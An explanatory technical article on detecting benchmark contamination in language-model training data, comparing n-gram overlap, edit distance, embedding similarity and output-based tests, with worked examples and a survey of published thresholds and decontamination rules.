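# Edit-distance and embedding-similarity tests for benchmark contamination, and where each breaks down

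## What the tests compare and what they need

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, each with a reference answer, that developers use to measure and compare AI models. For example, GSM8K has grade-school maths word problems, HumanEval has 164 short Python programming tasks, and MATH has problems from mathematics competitions. A language model answers every item, a script or a grader checks the answers, and the model's score is the share it got right. People care about the score because they expect it to predict how the model will do on similar problems, including ones it did not train on.

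Benchmark contamination occurs when a model's training data contains benchmark items or equivalent versions of them. It makes the model's score an unreliable predictor of how it will do on new problems, usually by inflating the score. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) compares it to giving students the problems and solutions before an exam. The students may not memorise the answers, but they will do better than students who hadn't seen them.

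Researchers use two kinds of similarity measure to find contamination. Edit distance measures difference in wording by counting the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one sequence into another. Embedding similarity estimates how close texts are in meaning. A neural network assigns each text a vector, called its embedding, and texts with similar meanings tend to get nearby vectors. Some tests apply these measures to training text. Another test, CDD (Contamination Detection via output Distribution), applies edit distance to a model's own answers.

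### How benchmark items reach training data

Language models train on text from much of the public web, which is also the source of many benchmarks. Each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified is a real bug report from one of 12 open-source Python repositories, with the human programmer's fix as the reference answer. Many developers train on those repositories anyway. Benchmark material can also enter training data through copies in other places. In its April 2026 system card (the technical report that accompanies a model) for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported finding a large fraction of the images in MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of exam-style questions with pictures, in its own training data, mainly from textbooks, homework-help sites and document crawls. Anthropic could not determine how much this had helped the model, and left the MMMU-Pro score out of the report.

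A less obvious route is forum discussion, where a question can appear without anybody having copied it from the benchmark. *MathArena* (2025), a project that tests models on new mathematics competitions, searched the internet for problems resembling those in the 2025 AIME, an American high-school contest. It found math.stackexchange threads for at least six of them, including one on counting sets that share a least common multiple. A resemblance is weaker evidence than a match, but it shows why even a new test isn't guaranteed to be free of contamination. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2024) say in *Generalization or Memorization* that items from upcoming benchmarks may also be in the training data before anyone publishes them.

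Synthetic data, meaning training text that another model wrote, can also contain reworded benchmark tasks. Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, searched CodeAlpaca, a set of 20,000 instruction examples generated by an OpenAI model, and found reworded versions of 21 HumanEval tasks, or 12.8% of the benchmark. One HumanEval task is to write a function that sums the numbers from 1 to n. CodeAlpaca has the same exercise with a different function name and a loop in place of Python's built-in sum. The model may have reproduced the task from HumanEval or generated an obvious exercise independently, but either way the reworded task ends up in the next model's training data.

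Benchmark material can still get into training data after developers filter it. Anthropic described a case in the November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5. The answer to one AIME question is the sum of the numerator and denominator of the probability that a random set of divisors of 2025 has 2025 as its least common multiple. The model made a small counting error and arrived at a probability of 27,903/32,768, then gave the sum of those two numbers as 237. Their sum is 60,671, but 237 is the correct answer to the question. Anthropic took this as a sign of memorisation, investigated, and found that rephrased AIME questions, official solutions and model-generated answers had all passed through its filters.

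### Exact and semantic duplicates

Which tests can find those leftovers depends on how closely they resemble the original item. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, define an exact duplicate as training text that contains a benchmark item word for word, apart from formatting. Exact duplicates still occur in carefully prepared data. The researchers searched the published training data of the model Olmo 3 and found at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles. The Olmo team has since fixed the error.

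A semantic duplicate poses the same task as a benchmark item, or a task that covers it, in different wording. Yang and colleagues found this pair inside the MATH benchmark itself, which comes with a training set that developers are free to use:

- Test item: "How many three-digit positive integers are multiples of 11?"
- Training item: "How many positive 3-digit numbers are divisible by 11?"

The answer to both is 81. A model that has learned to solve the training item can already solve the test item. Yang and colleagues counted 79 such reworded items in MATH's training set, or 1.6% of the number of test items (5,000). An exercise to find the number of three-digit multiples of any given integer would also count as a semantic duplicate, since it covers the case of 11.

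Terms vary from paper to paper. Yang and colleagues write of "rephrased samples", Dong and colleagues of "variants" and "implicit contamination", and Spiesberger and colleagues of "soft contamination". Song, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education*, take a broader view that includes solution fragments and records of discussions, which can survive the removal of exact copies and point a model to the answer. Ravaut, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models*, distinguish partial leaks, which contain only the question, from leaks of the question together with its answer.

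Nobody has settled when two problems count as equivalent. Yang and colleagues found a training problem and a test problem in GSM8K that have the same structure, a riddle about the ages of three relatives or friends, but different names and numbers. They consider it an open question whether this should count as contamination. Any reported share of contaminated items therefore depends partly on the definition used.

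### N-gram overlap, thresholds and errors

The usual baseline for finding duplicates is n-gram overlap, a match on a run of n consecutive words or tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The MATH test item above has nine words, so it contains seven 3-grams: "How many three-digit", "many three-digit positive", and so on. A filter searches the training text for each n-gram and reports any matches. Ravaut and colleagues record that developers have chosen different lengths: 13 words for GPT-3, 8 words for PaLM, 10 tokens for Llama 2, and a run of 50 characters for GPT-4. Some developers also set a threshold for how much must overlap. PaLM's developers counted an item as contaminated if at least 70% of its 8-grams appeared in the training data, while Anthropic, for Claude Opus 4.5, dropped any training document that had more than 40% 20-gram overlap with a benchmark.

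None of these settings catches the MATH pair. The longest run of words the two questions share is "How many", and a nine-word question cannot contain a 13-word run. Setting n to 2 would catch the pair, but it would also flag every other question in the corpus that begins with "How many".

That trade-off applies to every test in this field. Each one produces a score, and somebody has to pick a threshold, the score at which the test starts to call an item or a pair contaminated. Two numbers describe the consequences. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are truly contaminated. Recall is the share of contaminated cases that the test flags. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items, of which 100 are contaminated, and a test gives these results (the counts are invented):

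| | Contaminated | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 880 | 920 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Precision is 60/80, or 75%, and recall is 60/100, or 60%. The test classifies 940 of the 1,000 items correctly, but a test that never flagged anything would classify 900 correctly. A stricter threshold might flag only 32 items, 30 of them correctly, which raises precision to 94% and cuts recall to 30%. A looser one might flag 250 items and catch 90 of the 100 contaminated items, which lowers precision to 36%.

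Precision is much harder to maintain when the test judges pairs of texts instead of benchmark items, because almost no pairs are duplicates. Spiesberger and colleagues estimate that roughly 4 in every 10,000 training examples are semantic duplicates of any given item in MBPP, a benchmark of short Python tasks. At that rate, a search of 10,000 examples that finds all four duplicates but wrongly flags 1% of the rest returns about 100 false alarms, so its precision is below 4%. Both Spiesberger's team and Yang's team therefore use similarity only to draw up a shortlist, then use an LLM judge, a language model that decides whether two texts are duplicates, to check it.

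Recall has a different problem, because computing it requires knowing every contaminated case. Researchers know them all when they plant the contamination themselves, as they do in most experiments that compare detection methods. In a real training corpus, they know only the cases a search found, so a published contamination rate is often best read as a minimum.

### Searching the data or testing the model

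A corpus search compares training text with benchmark items, so it needs access to the training text. An output test needs only the model, because it examines what the model produces when given a benchmark item. Ravaut and colleagues make the same distinction, using the terms "open-data" and "closed-data" detection.

Developers can search their own training data, but outsiders can search only the few large corpora that are public. The makers of most leading models do not release their training data, and *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) gives this as the reason so many methods try to infer contamination from the model itself. Some of these methods need the probabilities that the model assigns to each token, which many commercial services do not provide. CDD needs only sampled text, so anyone who can send a model the same question repeatedly can run it.

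The two approaches also support different conclusions. A corpus search can establish that an item, or something equivalent, is in the training data, but not that its presence raised the model's score. Anthropic found most of the question-and-answer pairs of CharXiv, a benchmark about charts in scientific papers, in the training corpus of Claude Mythos Preview. It then rewrote 100 of the questions so that the answers changed but the difficulty stayed about the same, and the model scored higher on the rewritten questions than on the originals. If the original score had depended heavily on memorised answers, the score on the rewritten questions should have been lower.

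An output test looks for signs in a model's behaviour that it trained on a benchmark, and some signs are stronger evidence than others. OpenAI had GPT-5 probe three leading models for knowledge of SWE-bench Verified, and all three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem text for some tasks. A model is unlikely to reproduce a programmer's inline comment verbatim by coincidence, and OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. Most output tests rely on subtler statistical signs. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) concludes that current auditing methods cannot yet consistently verify that a model trained on a given benchmark.

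The absence of a trace is even weaker evidence. In *No Memorization, No Detection*, Sela (2026) trained a small model on GSM8K items repeated ten times, adjusting only a tiny fraction of its parameters. CDD then distinguished contaminated items from clean ones with 51% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. N-gram overlap, computed against the training file, classified every item correctly. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, recommends that auditors report "no contamination detected" as a result limited by their method and access, not as evidence that the training data is clean.

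CDD and corpus search can both use edit distance, but they compare different texts. Riddell, Ni and Cohan (2024), in *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models*, slide a window along the training code and measure how far each stretch is from a benchmark's reference solution. CDD uses no training text. It measures the edit distance between a model's sampled answers to an item and the same model's greedy answer, the one it gives when sampling randomness is switched off. If the answers are nearly identical, the model has probably memorised something. Dong and colleagues considered measuring distance from the reference answer instead, but decided against it because a model may have trained on a variant with a different correct answer. A high CDD score therefore shows that the model's answers to one question are repetitive, and any conclusion about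 the training data is an inference from that.

The table lists the three tests with typical settings. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. Peakedness is the share of a model's sampled answers within a small edit distance of its greedy answer.

| Test | Input | Score | Threshold | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit distance in a corpus search | Training text and benchmark items; for code, often the reference solutions | Edit distance adjusted for length, as a similarity from 0 to 100 | Riddell and colleagues tried 100, above 90 and above 80, using the higher of this score and one for program structure | The training text |
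| Embedding search | Embeddings of training text and of benchmark items | Cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point the same way | No agreed value: Yang and colleagues used 0.5 for one benchmark and 0.6 or 0.9 for another, depending on the embedding model | The training text and an embedding model |
| CDD | A model's repeated answers to one benchmark item | Peakedness, from 0 to 1 | Above 0.01 in Dong and colleagues, where "small" means at most 5% of the longest answer's length | Sampled text from the model |

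## Comparing training text with benchmark items by edit distance

### How the calculation works

A program finds the shortest way to edit one text into another by dynamic programming. It works out the fewest edits for the first few words of each text, then reuses those results for longer stretches. Trying every possible sequence of edits isn't feasible because there are too many.

One GSM8K problem begins "Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs per day". Yang and colleagues had a language model rephrase it, and the new version begins "Janet's ducks produce 16 eggs each day". Let D(i, j) be the edit distance between the first i words of the benchmark item and the first j words of the training text. Reducing i words to nothing takes i deletions, so D(i, 0) = i. Building j words from nothing takes j insertions, so D(0, j) = j. Every other value is the smallest of these:

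- D(i − 1, j) + 1, which deletes word i of the item
- D(i, j − 1) + 1, which inserts word j of the training text
- D(i − 1, j − 1) + c, where c is 0 if the two words are the same and 1 if one has to replace the other

The table below applies this rule to the two sentences, with the item down the side and the training text along the top. It leaves out "Janet's ducks", which adds nothing to the distance because it is the same in both.

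| | (start) | produce | 16 | eggs | each | day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| lay | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 16 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| eggs | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| per | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| day | 5 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Where the row and column have the same word, as with "16", the cell's value is the number diagonally up and to the left. Where "per" meets "each", the smallest value comes from adding 1 for a substitution to the diagonal number, which is also 1. The bottom right-hand cell gives the distance between the full sentences, which is 2, one for replacing "lay" with "produce" and one for replacing "per" with "each".

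### Units, length and windows

The same recurrence works on characters, words or tokens. The Janet sentences are 11 character edits apart, because replacing "lay" with "produce" takes seven and replacing "per" with "each" takes four. Cleaning up the text first helps, since a program that splits text at spaces treats "day" and "day." as different words. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026), a paper on training data for AI agents that work in a command-line terminal, describes converting everything to lower case and standard Unicode forms before any comparison.

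Program code needs different treatment, because a programmer can rename every variable without changing what the program does. One solution is to compare syntax trees. A syntax tree represents the structure of a program, such as a loop that contains an if-statement, and can leave out names and comments. A script writes each tree as a string and computes the edit distance between the strings.

A raw distance also means little without the length of the texts. Two edits are a lot in a seven-word sentence and almost nothing in a 700-word one. *Concerned with Data Contamination?* (2024), a study of code models, divides the distance by the length of the longer string and subtracts the result from 1. That gives a similarity between 0 and 1:

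similarity = 1 − (edit distance ÷ length of the longer text)

For the Janet sentences this is 1 − 2/7, or 0.71, in words and 1 − 11/38, also 0.71, in characters. Other formulas use the length of both strings. Dividing by the combined 14 words, for example, would give 0.86, so a published threshold is only usable together with its formula.

Training documents are usually much longer than benchmark items. A 5,000-word web page that contains a 52-word problem word for word is still 4,948 word edits away from it. Riddell and colleagues avoid this problem by sliding a window the length of the reference solution through the document, one character at a time, and keeping the best score. Setting the whole top row of the edit-distance table to 0 has a similar effect in one pass. A match can then start anywhere in the document, and the smallest number in the bottom row is the distance to the closest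 stretch of text.

### Why no threshold works for Janet's ducks

In the original problem, Janet eats three of the 16 eggs, bakes with four and sells the other nine for $2 each, so the answer is $18. Suppose a training text has the same problem with 61 eggs, so that Janet sells 54 and the answer is $108. A model that had memorised "$18" would get this version wrong.

| Opening sentence in the training text | Word edits | Similarity | Answer to the problem |
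|---|---|---|---|
| Janet's ducks produce 16 eggs each day | 2 | 0.71 | $18, as in the benchmark |
| Janet's ducks lay 61 eggs per day | 1 | 0.86 | $108 |

A threshold of 0.7 flags both texts, 0.8 flags only the one with the different answer, and 0.9 flags neither. No threshold flags only the paraphrase, because its similarity is 0.71 and the other text's is 0.86. Counting edits by character widens the gap, since changing 16 to 61 takes two edits out of 33 characters, for a similarity of 0.94, while the paraphrase stays at 0.71.

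The 61-egg version should arguably count as contamination too, since a model that has learned to solve it can probably solve the original. A threshold of 0.7 then gives the right result for both sentences, but it also flags "Janet's ducks eat 16 snails per day", which is two edits from the original and has the same score as the paraphrase.

Another possible fix is to count a changed number as three edits instead of one. The 61-egg sentence would then drop to 0.57, and the order would be right. But a text with "sixteen" in place of "16" would also score lower, so the same problem would remain. Edit distance doesn't distinguish the changes that matter from those that don't, and adding that distinction by hand means anticipating every kind of rewording.

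### Narrowing the search

Filling in one table is quick, but a corpus search needs a huge number of them. Comparing a 200-character solution with a 200-character window means filling in 40,000 cells, and a gigabyte of code has about a billion windows. Searching 60 gigabytes of code for solutions to the 500 test tasks in MBPP would therefore take roughly a billion billion cells. Riddell and colleagues estimated that searching just the Python files in the Stack, a large public collection of code, for MBPP's solutions would take 520,000 processor-hours, or about 59 years on a single processor core.

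The usual approach is to pick out candidates with a faster test and compute edit distance only on those. N-gram matching works well as the first test because a program can index all of a benchmark's n-grams and look up each stretch of training text. The pipeline in *MeditronFO* (2026), a project on medical language models, first picks out any training sample that shares an 8-gram with a benchmark prompt, then aligns the tokens of the two texts to decide whether the match is real. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* also treats 8-gram matches in mathematical expressions only as candidates, since a short run of symbols may just be a common formula.

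This shortcut does not miss close copies. If a copy of a 52-word item has five edits, those edits split the item into at most six unbroken pieces, which together keep at least 47 words. At least one piece must therefore have eight or more words, so an 8-gram search will find the copy.

Heavier rewriting can keep a pair from being compared at all. The full Janet problem and its rephrased version share runs of at most four words, such as "at the farmers' market". An 8-gram search doesn't select the pair as a candidate, so the program never computes its edit distance, and lowering the threshold makes no difference.

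### Thresholds in published work

*Textbooks Are All You Need* (2023), the report on the small code model phi-1, was an early attempt to go beyond n-grams in checking for contamination. The developers had trained phi-1 on about 880,000 short Python exercises written by another language model, and they checked whether these overlapped with HumanEval. A 13-gram search matched four HumanEval tasks, but all four were false positives. In one case, the two texts shared only a definition of the frequency of an integer.

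They also compared the exercises with HumanEval by the edit distance between syntax trees, expressed as a match rate, and by the distance between embeddings. They kept the embedding threshold fixed and varied the match-rate threshold, removing 42,500 exercises at 0.95 and 354,000 (40% of the total) at 0.8.

In the report's example pair with a match rate of 1.0, one task is to find the two closest numbers in a list and the other is to find the two closest holes on a line. At 0.96, the second task is to find the average of the two closest numbers, which takes nearly the same code but is a different task. At 0.9, the two functions have little in common except a loop. One lists the prefixes of a string, and the other increases each number in a list by how many numbers come after it.

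Phi-1 scored 50.6% on HumanEval before any data was removed. After its developers retrained it on the reduced data, it scored 50.6% at the 0.95 setting and 45.1% at 0.8. They took this as evidence that contamination did not explain the model's performance, since even the lowest score was above the 41.5% of StarCoder, a much larger model. The drop at 0.8 is hard to interpret because removing similar exercises also shrank the exercise set by 40%, and either change could have lowered the score.

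Riddell and colleagues also combined edit distance with a structural comparison. For each benchmark task, they kept the 500 stretches of training code with the highest edit-distance scores. When they searched the Stack for MBPP tasks, 95% of the 500th-highest scores were below 72 out of 100, a level at which they judged the code irrelevant. They then scored the 500 stretches for structural similarity with Dolos, a plagiarism detector for programming courses that looks for shared runs in syntax trees. The final score is the higher of the edit-distance and Dolos scores.

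Two of their examples show why they used both:

| MBPP task | Closest code in the Stack | Edit-distance score | Structure score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the fewest square numbers that add up to a given number | The same function, mostly commented out | 91 | 0 |
| Check whether all the numbers in a list are different | A function called "is_simple" that runs the same check on a graph | 79 | 93 |

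Syntax trees omit commented-out lines, so the structure score does not detect the first match at all. The second match has new names and return values, which lower its edit-distance score to below 80, the lowest cut-off the researchers used.

They reported results at several thresholds. In the Stack, 18.9% of HumanEval tasks had a match with a score of 100, 39.6% had one above 90, and 63.4% had one above 80, so the estimate of contamination more than triples as the threshold drops from 100 to 80. Even the lowest figure is striking, because the makers of the Stack had already removed HumanEval and MBPP matches from it by string matching. *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution* (2024) later used the method's edit-distance score without its structure score, and found its own training set almost free of contamination. Edit distance alone would give the "is_simple" match a score of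 only 79.

The developers of Alibaba's Qwen models used the longest common subsequence, a measure closely related to edit distance. It is the longest list of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If insertions and deletions are the only edits allowed, the distance between two texts is their combined length minus twice the length of this list. According to the *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024), the developers stripped out punctuation and symbols, then removed a training text if its longest common subsequence with a benchmark item had at least 13 tokens and was at least 60% as long as the shorter text. The *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* (2024) describes a similar rule, which removes a text if it shares a 13-gram with a benchmark item and has a subsequence ratio above 0.6.

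Adding the subsequence condition to an n-gram filter can only make it remove less text, so the benefit must be fewer false positives, although both reports present the condition as a way to reduce false negatives, meaning contaminated texts that the filter misses. When the Qwen2 developers used 13-gram overlap alone, it marked 75% of HumanEval as contaminated, and they concluded that most of the samples it marked across their benchmarks were false positives.

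Applying the Qwen2.5-Math rule to Janet's ducks gives the wrong result again. The full problem has 52 words and the rephrased version has 54. They have 30 words in common in the same order, which is 58% of the shorter text, and they don't share a 13-gram. The rule therefore keeps the paraphrase. The 61-egg version has 51 of the 52 words in order, including an unbroken run of 48, so the rule removes it. (Qwen's developers count tokens instead of words, which would change these figures slightly.)

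### What developers disclose

Most developers use simpler rules than these. Spiesberger and colleagues collected the decontamination methods disclosed for nine model releases, from GPT-3 to Claude Opus 4.5. Every method that the developers named compares wording, and the n-gram lengths they gave were between 10 and 20. Only Google mentioned semantic filtering, for Gemini 2.5, and it didn't describe the method. For newer releases, developers often omit decontamination from their reports or refer readers to older ones.

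The Claude Opus 4.5 system card fits this pattern. Besides applying the 20-gram rule, Anthropic removed any document that contained at least five exact question-and-answer pairs from a benchmark. It also removed documents with canary strings, distinctive character sequences that benchmark makers add to their files so that developers can find and exclude them. A canary string works even when the surrounding text has been heavily changed, but only if whoever copied or rewrote the benchmark kept the string. Staff then searched the data by hand for descriptions and fragments of benchmarks. For the later Claude Mythos Preview, according to the web summary *Benchmark Contamination*, Anthropic also filtered images by perceptual hash, a fingerprint that stays nearly the same when somebody resizes or recompresses a picture.

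*Olmo 3* (2025), which gives more detail than most reports, describes a tool called decon that checks n-grams at regular intervals through each document. When one matches a benchmark, the tool counts how many neighbouring n-grams also match and removes the document if the count is high enough. The developers chose the threshold by reading through many results. They concentrated on midtraining, a later stage of training on a smaller and more carefully chosen set of data, because earlier research suggested that models memorise most near the end of training. Their first version failed to remove the SQuAD v2 benchmark because of a preprocessing error.

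Most other recent projects follow the same approach. *OctoLong* (2026), on training models with long stretches of code, has one of the simplest rules, similar to that of the *Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report* (2024). *K2-Horizon* (2026), on a family of open models with up to 375 billion parameters, uses a modified version of decon. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025), on a cybersecurity model, is an exception because it adds an embedding search.

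| Source | Initial match | Further condition |
|---|---|---|
| *Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report* | 10 words | None |
| *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* | 13-gram | Longest common subsequence ratio above 0.6 |
| *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* | 8-gram | More than 50% of tokens match; a separate embedding search follows |
| Anthropic, for Claude Opus 4.5 | 20-gram | More than 40% overlap |
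| *Olmo 3* | n-gram, sampled at intervals | Enough neighbouring n-grams match |
| *MeditronFO* | 8-gram | Token alignment |
| *OctoLong* | 13-gram | None |
| *K2-Horizon* | 8-gram in the question | Overlap score of at least 0.85 |

The settings are sometimes hard to determine. Spiesberger and colleagues list Olmo 3 as using 13-grams, while *K2-Horizon* gives decon's default as 5. The K2-Horizon developers raised it to 8 for questions so that a match would need a longer overlap. Their version of the score weights rare n-grams more heavily than common ones and requires short items to match more closely than long ones.

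By the time of the K2-Horizon report, the developers had used their search to remove 88,625 documents, which contained 197,149 matches with benchmark items. About 172,000 of those matches scored 0.95 or higher, so most were nearly exact copies. MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and its harder successor MMLU-Pro accounted for 85% of the total. The developers state that their search will not find paraphrased or translated items. When Spiesberger and colleagues reproduced several published filters and ran them on confirmed semantic duplicates, no single filter removed more than 6.5% of them.

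## Searching training text by embeddings and setting the threshold

Embedding search is the usual way to look for duplicates that filters based on wording miss. It compares vectors instead of words, so the paraphrase of Janet's ducks can score high even though it shares no 8-gram with the original. Spiesberger and colleagues tested this on duplicates they had generated, and in most cases cosine similarity separated duplicates from other pairs better than measures of shared words did. The main difficulty is choosing the score above which a pair counts as a duplicate.

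### Preparing the text

An embedding model gives each text a single vector, so a short benchmark problem in a long web page has very little effect on the page's vector. The first step is therefore to split the corpus into chunks.

Spiesberger's team searched the training data of Olmo 3 in chunks of 50 to 2,048 tokens. A chunk of 2,048 tokens is roughly 1,500 words, so its embedding can barely reflect a short problem within it. The 50-token minimum excludes a question like "How many positive 3-digit numbers are divisible by 11?" unless it comes with a worked solution. A chunk boundary can also split a problem.

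The next choice is whether to embed the question, the answer or both. One MBPP task asks for a function that finds the volume of a sphere, and one of its duplicates in the Olmo 3 data is a three-line function called "VolSphere" with no description. A search that used only the question could easily miss it. The researchers therefore embedded MBPP's questions and answers separately when they searched the pretraining data, which is mostly web text and code. For instruction data, where each example has a prompt and a response, they joined the question and answer to match that format.

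*Tulu 3* (2024), which describes a family of open models, compares only the prompts. Instruction datasets often pair old prompts with new responses written by a language model, so a copied question can come with an answer that doesn't match the benchmark's.

Some researchers also standardize the text before embedding it. *TRACER* (Di, Huang and Zhang, 2026), a method for finding contamination in code training sets, uses a language model to rewrite every task into one template, with the objective, input, output and constraints in the same order. Without this step, the F1 score of the whole pipeline fell from 0.91 to 0.72. (F1 combines precision and recall into one number, which is 1 only if both are perfect.) Rewriting is practical for 75,000 exercises but would be very expensive for terabytes of web text.

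The same model then has to embed both the training text and the benchmark items. Each model has its own coordinate system, so vectors from different models can't be meaningfully compared.

For the Olmo 3 search, the researchers used llama-embed-nemotron-8B, which ranked second on a public leaderboard for embedding models. They embedded about 260 GB of text: a 1% sample of the pretraining data and all of the data from later training stages. This took about two days on eight Nvidia H100 GPUs. At that rate, embedding all of the pretraining data would take around 200 days, and the team did not have the budget for it.

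Embedding a text takes more compute than comparing two vectors, but the model only has to embed each text once. Each comparison then takes only multiplication and addition, whereas edit distance requires a program to fill in a new table for every pair. An embedding search can therefore compare each benchmark item with the whole corpus, in this case about 350 million texts, without first using n-grams to narrow it down.

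### Calculating cosine similarity

Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors, a and b, and ignores their lengths:

cosine similarity = (a · b) ÷ (length of a × length of b)

The dot product, a · b, is the sum of the products of matching coordinates. The length of a vector is the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of coordinates, but the calculation is the same with two. Suppose a benchmark item has the embedding (4, 3). Its length is √(16 + 9) = 5, and so is the length of every other vector in this invented example:

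| Training text | Embedding | Dot product with (4, 3) | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A paraphrase of the item | (3, 4) | 12 + 12 = 24 | 24/25 = 0.96 |
| A different problem on the same topic | (5, 0) | 20 + 0 = 20 | 20/25 = 0.80 |
| An unrelated text | (−3, 4) | −12 + 12 = 0 | 0/25 = 0 |

Some papers instead use the straight-line distance between embeddings. Ravaut and colleagues report that the phi-1 developers did this after scaling every vector to length 1. The squared distance then equals 2 − 2 × cosine similarity, so both measures rank pairs in the same order. A cosine similarity of 0.8 corresponds to a distance of 0.63.

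### Keeping the top matches or everything above a threshold

Once every pair has a score, the program can keep either all pairs above a threshold or the k highest-scoring training texts for each benchmark item.

A similarity threshold can return no matches or millions of them. A top-k search always returns k matches, which makes the amount of checking predictable, but it does so even when none of them are duplicates. For example, the highest similarity between the Olmo 3 data and MuSR, a benchmark that includes long murder mysteries, was about 0.4. The researchers read through the top matches, all of which a threshold of 0.5 would have excluded, and found no duplicates.

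The choice of k matters a lot for some benchmarks. CodeForces is a set of competitive programming problems, and Spiesberger and colleagues searched for duplicates of 468 of them:

| Benchmark | Items whose closest match is a duplicate | Items with a duplicate in the top 100 |
|---|---|---|
| CodeForces | 28.4% | 75.9% |
| MBPP | 90% | 100% |

(An appendix gives 77.5% instead of 75.9%.) Checking only the closest match would have missed more than 60% of the CodeForces problems that the deeper search found to be contaminated. MBPP's tasks are short and common, such as picking the even numbers out of a list, so the closest text is usually a duplicate. CodeForces problems often include a story, and the text with the most similar story may not use the same algorithm. In 63% of the CodeForces duplicates, the two problems had the same algorithm but different statements.

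Yang and colleagues used k = 1 in some of their searches, including the one for HumanEval tasks in CodeAlpaca. A larger k might have found more contamination, but every extra match needs checking. Checking 100 matches for each of the 468 CodeForces problems in each of Olmo 3's five datasets requires 234,000 judgements.

### Published thresholds

The most common threshold is 0.8. Lee, Hunter and Ruiz (2023) used it in *Platypus* to clean a set of about 25,000 questions for training models in science and logic. They flagged every training question with a similarity above 0.8 to any benchmark question, then read the flagged questions and sorted them into near copies, a grey area and questions that looked similar but had different answers. In one grey-area pair, both questions ask for the largest organ of the human body, but the correct option is "epidermis" in one and "skin" in the other.

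Lee and colleagues counted only the near copies as true contamination, but they removed all three groups to be safe. The threshold therefore determined what stayed in the training set, and they do not explain why they chose 0.8. They used the same threshold to remove near-duplicates within the training set itself.

Di and colleagues chose their thresholds by labelling 225 pairs of tasks by hand and testing values in steps of 0.05. They chose 0.6 as the lower threshold because it kept recall above 90%, and 0.9 as the upper one because precision was above 90% there. Pairs at 0.6 or below count as unrelated, pairs at 0.9 or above count as the same task, and a language model judges the pairs in between.

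This arrangement cut the number of pairs that the language model had to process from 171,654 to 13,489, and the cost from $1,636 to $129, with no loss of accuracy. However, the researchers drew their pairs only from those with a similarity above 0.5, so the recall figure does not count any contaminated pairs below that as misses.

In a test without the language model, a single threshold tuned on the same labelled pairs had an F1 score of 0.58 at separating contaminated pairs from clean ones, compared with 0.92 for the full pipeline.

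*What Should We Remove?* (Xin, 2026) examines 16 open sets of maths problems for reinforcement learning, in which a program checks the model's answers. In the pipeline Xin studied, a pair can become a candidate through embedding similarity if it scores at least 0.80. An LLM judge then labels some of the candidates. A pair the judge has not seen counts as contaminated if its similarity is at least 0.95 and the final answers match.

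| Source | Embedding model | Threshold | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | A SentenceTransformers model | 0.8 | Remove everything above it |
| Yang and colleagues, for MMLU | multi-qa-MiniLM and a multilingual model | 0.5 | Flag as contaminated |
| Yang and colleagues, for HumanEval | multi-qa-MiniLM | 0.6 | Flag as contaminated |
| Yang and colleagues, for HumanEval | CodeLlama | 0.9 | Flag as contaminated |
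| Di and colleagues | jina-embeddings-v3 | 0.6 and 0.9 | Send pairs in between to a language model |
| Spiesberger and colleagues | llama-embed-nemotron-8B | Top 0.1% for each item | Sample for an LLM judge |
| Xin | Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 0.80, and 0.95 with a matching answer | Select candidates, and flag those without a label |

*Tulu 3* tried embeddings but went back to n-grams, because it was hard to tell real paraphrases from texts of the same kind. Partial 8-gram matches also had the advantage of catching maths problems in which only the numbers had changed.

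### Why a threshold does not carry over

A threshold of 0.8 is strict for one embedding model and loose for another. Developers train these models to give related texts higher scores than unrelated ones, and that doesn't fix what the scores should be. Suppose a second model produces the same vectors as in the invented example above, except that it adds 5 to every coordinate. The benchmark item moves from (4, 3) to (9, 8), and the scores change:

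| Training text | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| A paraphrase of the item | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| A different problem on the same topic | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| An unrelated text | 0 | 0.81 |

Both models rank the three texts in the same order, but with the second model, a threshold of 0.8 flags even the unrelated text. Some real models also give unrelated texts high scores, particularly those trained to generate text. This is consistent with the thresholds Yang and colleagues needed for HumanEval, which were 0.9 for CodeLlama, a model that writes code, but only 0.6 for multi-qa-MiniLM, a model trained to match questions with answers.

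The same similarity threshold can produce very different results with different embedding models. Yang and colleagues used 0.5 for both embedding models they tested on MMLU. On reworded questions about US history, multi-qa-MiniLM had an F1 score of 0.805, while the multilingual model scored 0.111. The multilingual model scored 0.985 on Chinese translations of the same questions, an odd result that the paper doesn't explain. Spiesberger and colleagues tried a threshold of 0.8 with UniXcoder, an older model for code, and it caught only 0.2% of the MBPP duplicates they had already confirmed.

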